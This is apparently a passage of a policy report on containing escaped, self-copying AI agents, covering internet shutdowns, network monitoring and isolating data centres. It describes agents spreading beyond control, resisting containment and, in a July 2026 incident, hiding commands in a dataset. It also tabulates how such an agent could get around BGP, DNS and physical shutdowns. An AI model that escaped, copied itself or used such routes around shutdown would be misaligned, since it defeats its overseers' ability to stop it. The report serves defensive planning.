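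The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on cybersecurity duties, requires providers to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. But the duty concerns incidents that seriously affect the provider's own services, so an attack on other companies from one home connection would rarely qualify. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosts to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, which covers cloud hosts but not ordinary access providers.

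If the provider did nothing, it would probably face little legal risk at first. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies weren't liable for a terrorist attack just because they had failed to remove the group behind it from their services. The court observed that internet and phone companies don't normally become culpable by serving the public. In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a company that merely carries traffic, as long as it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the content. A court order would increase the risk in both places, because the provider could face penalties for ignoring it.

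The law therefore often permits providers to act but rarely requires them to. In a competitive market, a provider that disconnects a customer loses revenue and has to handle the customer's complaints, while the benefits go mostly to other people, so some providers will do the minimum. A narrow duty to investigate well-documented complaints could make them do more without requiring anyone to search all traffic. It would probably be compatible with Article 8 of the DSA because it would concern specific cases.

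### The dispute over wider monitoring

Civil liberties groups have good reasons to resist letting access providers screen all traffic for agents that behave suspiciously, as some people may want, instead of only responding to complaints. A provider would have to analyse everyone's connections to find a few harmful agents. Monitoring an agent also amounts to monitoring its owner, because the agent runs the owner's errands, such as booking a doctor or finding a lawyer.

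Once a provider has equipment that can recognise which AI services its customers use, police, copyright owners and advertisers may want access to the results for other purposes. Better rules could limit this, but since the Sixth Circuit's ruling, American customers have had little federal protection against their access providers. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* describes an earlier gap in protection. In 1928, the Supreme Court held in *Olmstead* that wiretapping without a physical intrusion wasn't a search under the Constitution, and Congress didn't restrict the practice until 1934.

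Supporters of monitoring reply that operators already monitor traffic for floods, spam and infected computers, and that most people accept this. Counting failed connections doesn't require reading anyone's messages. Victims have privacy interests too, since an agent that breaks into a hospital can copy thousands of medical records. Agents can also finish an attack before anyone complains.

This reply justifies some continuous monitoring. A scan detector that keeps only the addresses of machines with many failed connections needs few resources, is fairly accurate and is not very intrusive. The case for fingerprinting all customers' traffic is much weaker, because most of the alarms would probably be false. A more accurate system would wrongly flag fewer people, but it would still analyse every customer's traffic.

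A provider could reduce the harm by deleting flow records after a few days, inspecting a connection closely only after a complaint or a clear technical alarm, and letting customers challenge a block. It could also publish how many customers it restricted and how often it did so by mistake. Regulators would then have some evidence of whether the monitoring was catching attackers or mostly inconveniencing people whose agents did nothing wrong.

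## Shutting down large parts of the internet

Blocking one connection or closing one account would do little against an agent that had copied itself onto thousands of machines in dozens of countries. None of the incidents described so far involved copying on that scale, but some researchers have asked whether governments could contain such an agent by shutting down all or a large part of the internet. The agent would almost certainly be self-hosted, because a model provider could stop a hosted-model agent by refusing its requests.

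### The RAND analysis

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers an extreme case in which an AI system outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. The system can survive without human maintainers. Vermeer examines only measures that have global reach and that the United States could take alone at short notice. These are an internet shutdown, nuclear explosions in space that could damage electronics on the ground, and AI tools that would compete with the escaped system or hunt it down.

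The paper discusses three ways to shut down the internet:

| Method | What the government would have to do | Main obstacle | How the agent might cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating BGP | Make nearly all of the largest carriers withdraw their routes at once | Most of these carriers are probably outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller networks |
| Disrupting DNS | Shut down all 13 root servers | Other DNS servers keep copies of the data | Use IP addresses directly |
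| Physical disconnection | Disable exchange points and undersea cables | There are too many of them, and private links besides | Use whatever links remain |

If the largest carriers all withdrew their BGP routes, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But nobody publishes a full list of these carriers, and monitoring systems would probably detect the change and start reversing it. The government could also try to revoke the certificates used by BGPSec, a more secure version of BGP. This would affect few networks, since only 15% of respondents to a small 2022 survey had reviewed or tested an early version of BGPSec.

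DNS looks like an easier target. The root servers are at the top of the system and direct other DNS servers to the registries for endings such as .com. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are all friendly countries. However, Vermeer expects that stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find websites, while an agent that had saved the addresses it needed could carry on.

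Physical disconnection would be harder for an agent to get around, but much harder to carry out. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting them all would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites and large companies' private links would still work.

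A partial shutdown like this would probably hinder copying more than coordination. If an agent could send 10 megabits a second over the remaining links, copying a one-terabyte model would take about nine days, and copying a small 12-gigabyte model would take less than three hours. A short message to another copy would still arrive almost immediately.

Vermeer concludes that none of these methods is likely to be reliable, and that even a successful shutdown would only contain the agent, so someone would still have to remove it from every machine. This conclusion depends partly on assuming that the United States acts alone and without preparation. Vermeer accepts that countries might have other options if they planned together before a crisis. The analysis also leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

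### What a disconnected agent can still do

A self-hosted agent doesn't need the internet to run, so as long as its computer has power, it can keep choosing actions and carrying them out on any system it can still connect to. An agent inside a hospital's network could go on deleting files and breaking into other machines on that network during a complete internet shutdown. Hundreds of copies in one data centre could still work together over its internal network.

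The agent would lose contact with copies of itself elsewhere, so they couldn't divide up work or warn each other about new defences. It couldn't attack distant targets or copy itself to new machines across the internet. It would also lose control of any computers it ran remotely, along with any online income that paid for them.

Defenders would lose much the same things, and they may need them more. German police removed Emotet by sending an uninstaller over the internet. Cloud hosts normally freeze machines remotely, and software companies send out security fixes online. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened in July 2026 by comparing evidence, and they could hardly have done this so quickly without a connection. A security team that used a hosted language model to read its logs would lose access to it, although Hugging Face could have continued with the model it ran itself.

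A long shutdown would probably favour the agent. A copy of the agent can sit on an idle computer for weeks and lose almost nothing, while people would soon have trouble paying for food or getting medical care. The shutdown would therefore need to be short, and defenders would need a way to find the copies while it lasted.

### Egypt and Iran

Governments regularly shut down the internet within a single country, usually to suppress protests. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) reports that the number of shutdowns in 2025 broke the record set in 2024.

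Egypt's government ordered an internet shutdown on 27 January 2011, and Iran's ordered one on 8 January 2026. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs the Egyptian shutdown from routing data and other measurements. The Iranian figures come from several monitoring organisations, including the network company Kentik, whose *Iran Goes Dark as Government Cuts Itself Off from Internet* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

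| | Egypt, 2011 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Withdrawing BGP routes | Mostly blocking traffic while many routes stayed in place |
| Speed | About 2,500 of 2,928 address blocks disappeared within 20 minutes | About seven hours from the first withdrawn routes to disconnection |
| Completeness | 1% of test messages got an answer, compared with 16–17% normally | Traffic fell to a fraction of a percent of its earlier level |
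| Exceptions | The stock exchange and two banks stayed online for nearly four days | Officials later readmitted selected services |
| First signs of recovery | After five and a half days | After ten days |

The Egyptian and Iranian governments each needed to control only a few companies. All of Egypt's undersea cable links passed through one building owned by the state telecoms company. Radsch (2011) reports that the four leading access providers received their orders on 27 January and complied shortly after midnight. A smaller provider, Noor, stayed online for several more days, probably because it served large international companies. Iran has two main gateways to the outside world, and according to Kentik, the state telecoms company handles the vast majority of the traffic.

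Iran's method was less visible from the outside. The Internet Society shows that Iranian machines stopped responding while overall BGP measurements stayed normal. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* reports that the country was still almost entirely cut off days later. A report cited in IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* says the shutdown also took down Iran's domestic network, which had kept working during a shutdown in 2025. An agent in Iran would have had trouble reaching other Iranian networks as well as foreign ones.

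The Egyptian shutdown also stopped most of the country's computers infected with Conficker, a program that spreads by itself, from attacking machines abroad. Dainotti and colleagues monitored a large range of unused addresses, which constantly receive scans from infected machines, and found that scans from these computers dropped almost as soon as the routes disappeared. The computers were still infected, though, and could presumably infect others on the same local network.

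AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) puts the cost of the shutdown at about $18 million a day, based on services that made up 3 to 4% of Egypt's economic output. The OECD warned that the long-term cost might be higher, because foreign companies would no longer trust the networks. The same share of today's world output, very roughly $120 trillion a year, would be $10–13 billion a day. A global shutdown would probably cost much more, since far more of the economy now depends on the internet than in Egypt in 2011.

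*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of expected deaths or billions of dollars in expected damage. A global shutdown would do that much damage on its first day, so it would make sense only against an agent that threatened far greater harm.

Governments would also face pressure to make exceptions. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) lists government websites, approved news outlets, banks, shopping apps and some health services among the services Iran allowed back online. Exceptions like these would save lives and money during an AI emergency, but an agent could try to communicate through any service that stayed online. The July agents passed commands through an ordinary dataset, so they might be able to do the same through an approved website.

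### RAND's crisis exercises

Before shutting anything down, a government would also need to know that an AI agent was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which groups of 11 to 14 people, including current and former government officials and researchers, played senior American security officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits cars, drones, robots and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

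The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A mistake about the source could ruin the response, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

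Working out the source may take more than a week. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face didn't link OpenAI's agents to the break-in until 12 days after the agents reached the internet, even though both companies wanted to find the source and the agents weren't trying to start a war.

The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. In all four exercises, they questioned whether the United States could shut down vehicles, robots and industrial control systems on a wide scale, and wanted to know which systems to unplug first. Players in one exercise pointed out that the agents might have compromised ordinary communications, so the response would need a separate, trusted channel.

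The exercises lasted only two hours each and can't show which measures would work. But the players, who included former senior government officials, felt they lacked a plan. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed.

### Isolating a data centre, region or network

Smaller shutdowns are easier to carry out and do less damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts emergency measures into three classes by severity. Measures in the mildest class affect at most one facility. The middle class includes disconnecting parts of the network or shutting down a cloud region, which is a group of data centres in one area. The most severe class includes widespread shutdowns of power and industry, which could endanger billions of people by interrupting supplies of food, water and medicine.

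| Target | What isolation could achieve | Who else it affects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | Stops copies there from reaching outside machines | Customers with no backup elsewhere | The agent has already left |
| One cloud region | Contains an agent that has spread among nearby data centres | Possibly thousands of businesses and public services | Copies run in other regions or at other hosts |
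| One company's or country's network | Limits spread to the rest of the internet | Everyone who depends on that network | Copies run elsewhere, or another link stays open |

A cloud host could isolate a data centre from the internet while keeping its own management connection. It could then freeze machines, collect evidence and look for copies of the agent. It would also need to restrict traffic inside the building, or the agent could keep attacking other customers there. Isolating one data centre is much more useful to defenders than a global shutdown, because everyone outside it can still communicate.

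In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres, but doubt that anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. The most capable models need expensive hardware, which should make their copies easier to find, but a smaller model might be good enough for an agent whose main goals are to survive and steal passwords.

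Speed matters because an agent that copies itself can spread exponentially. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 8 after three days and 4,096 after 12 days, which is how long it took to link the July break-in to OpenAI. This rate is invented, and a real agent might run out of suitable machines first, but isolating one data centre on the third day could still stop an agent that isolating a hundred on the twelfth would not.

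This is the main reason to prepare. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast containment measures. Governments should consider requiring companies to report incidents. Cloud hosts and carriers could similarly decide in advance who may isolate a region, which hospitals and emergency services must stay connected, and how staff will reach each other if the usual channels fail.

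Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Against an agent that actively resists control, Gruetzemacher prefers increasingly severe steps, each of which needs higher-level approval and stays in place until investigators are confident that the threat is gone. In the first hours, though, an operator may not know which kind of incident it faces.

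Automatic isolation seems reasonable for a developer's own test systems, where a false alarm does little harm. Isolating a whole cloud region by mistake could do serious damage, and an attacker might trigger a false alarm deliberately to take thousands of companies offline. A person should probably approve isolation on that scale, but they would have to decide within minutes, so the host needs to set the criteria beforehand.

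Governments could also misuse a system for disconnecting whole networks. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026) argues that Iran is moving from temporary shutdowns to a lasting system in which the state decides who may use the global internet. A national switch built for AI emergencies could make similar controls easier elsewhere, regardless of the emergency laws. Letting a cloud host isolate its own data centres creates much less of this risk.

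Isolation also has to last until the defenders have removed the agent. Gruetzemacher warns that if they reconnect a region while copies remain, the danger returns to roughly its previous level, and suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete. A cloud host could do this a few machines at a time, restoring clean backups and watching for unexpected connections before reopening the region.
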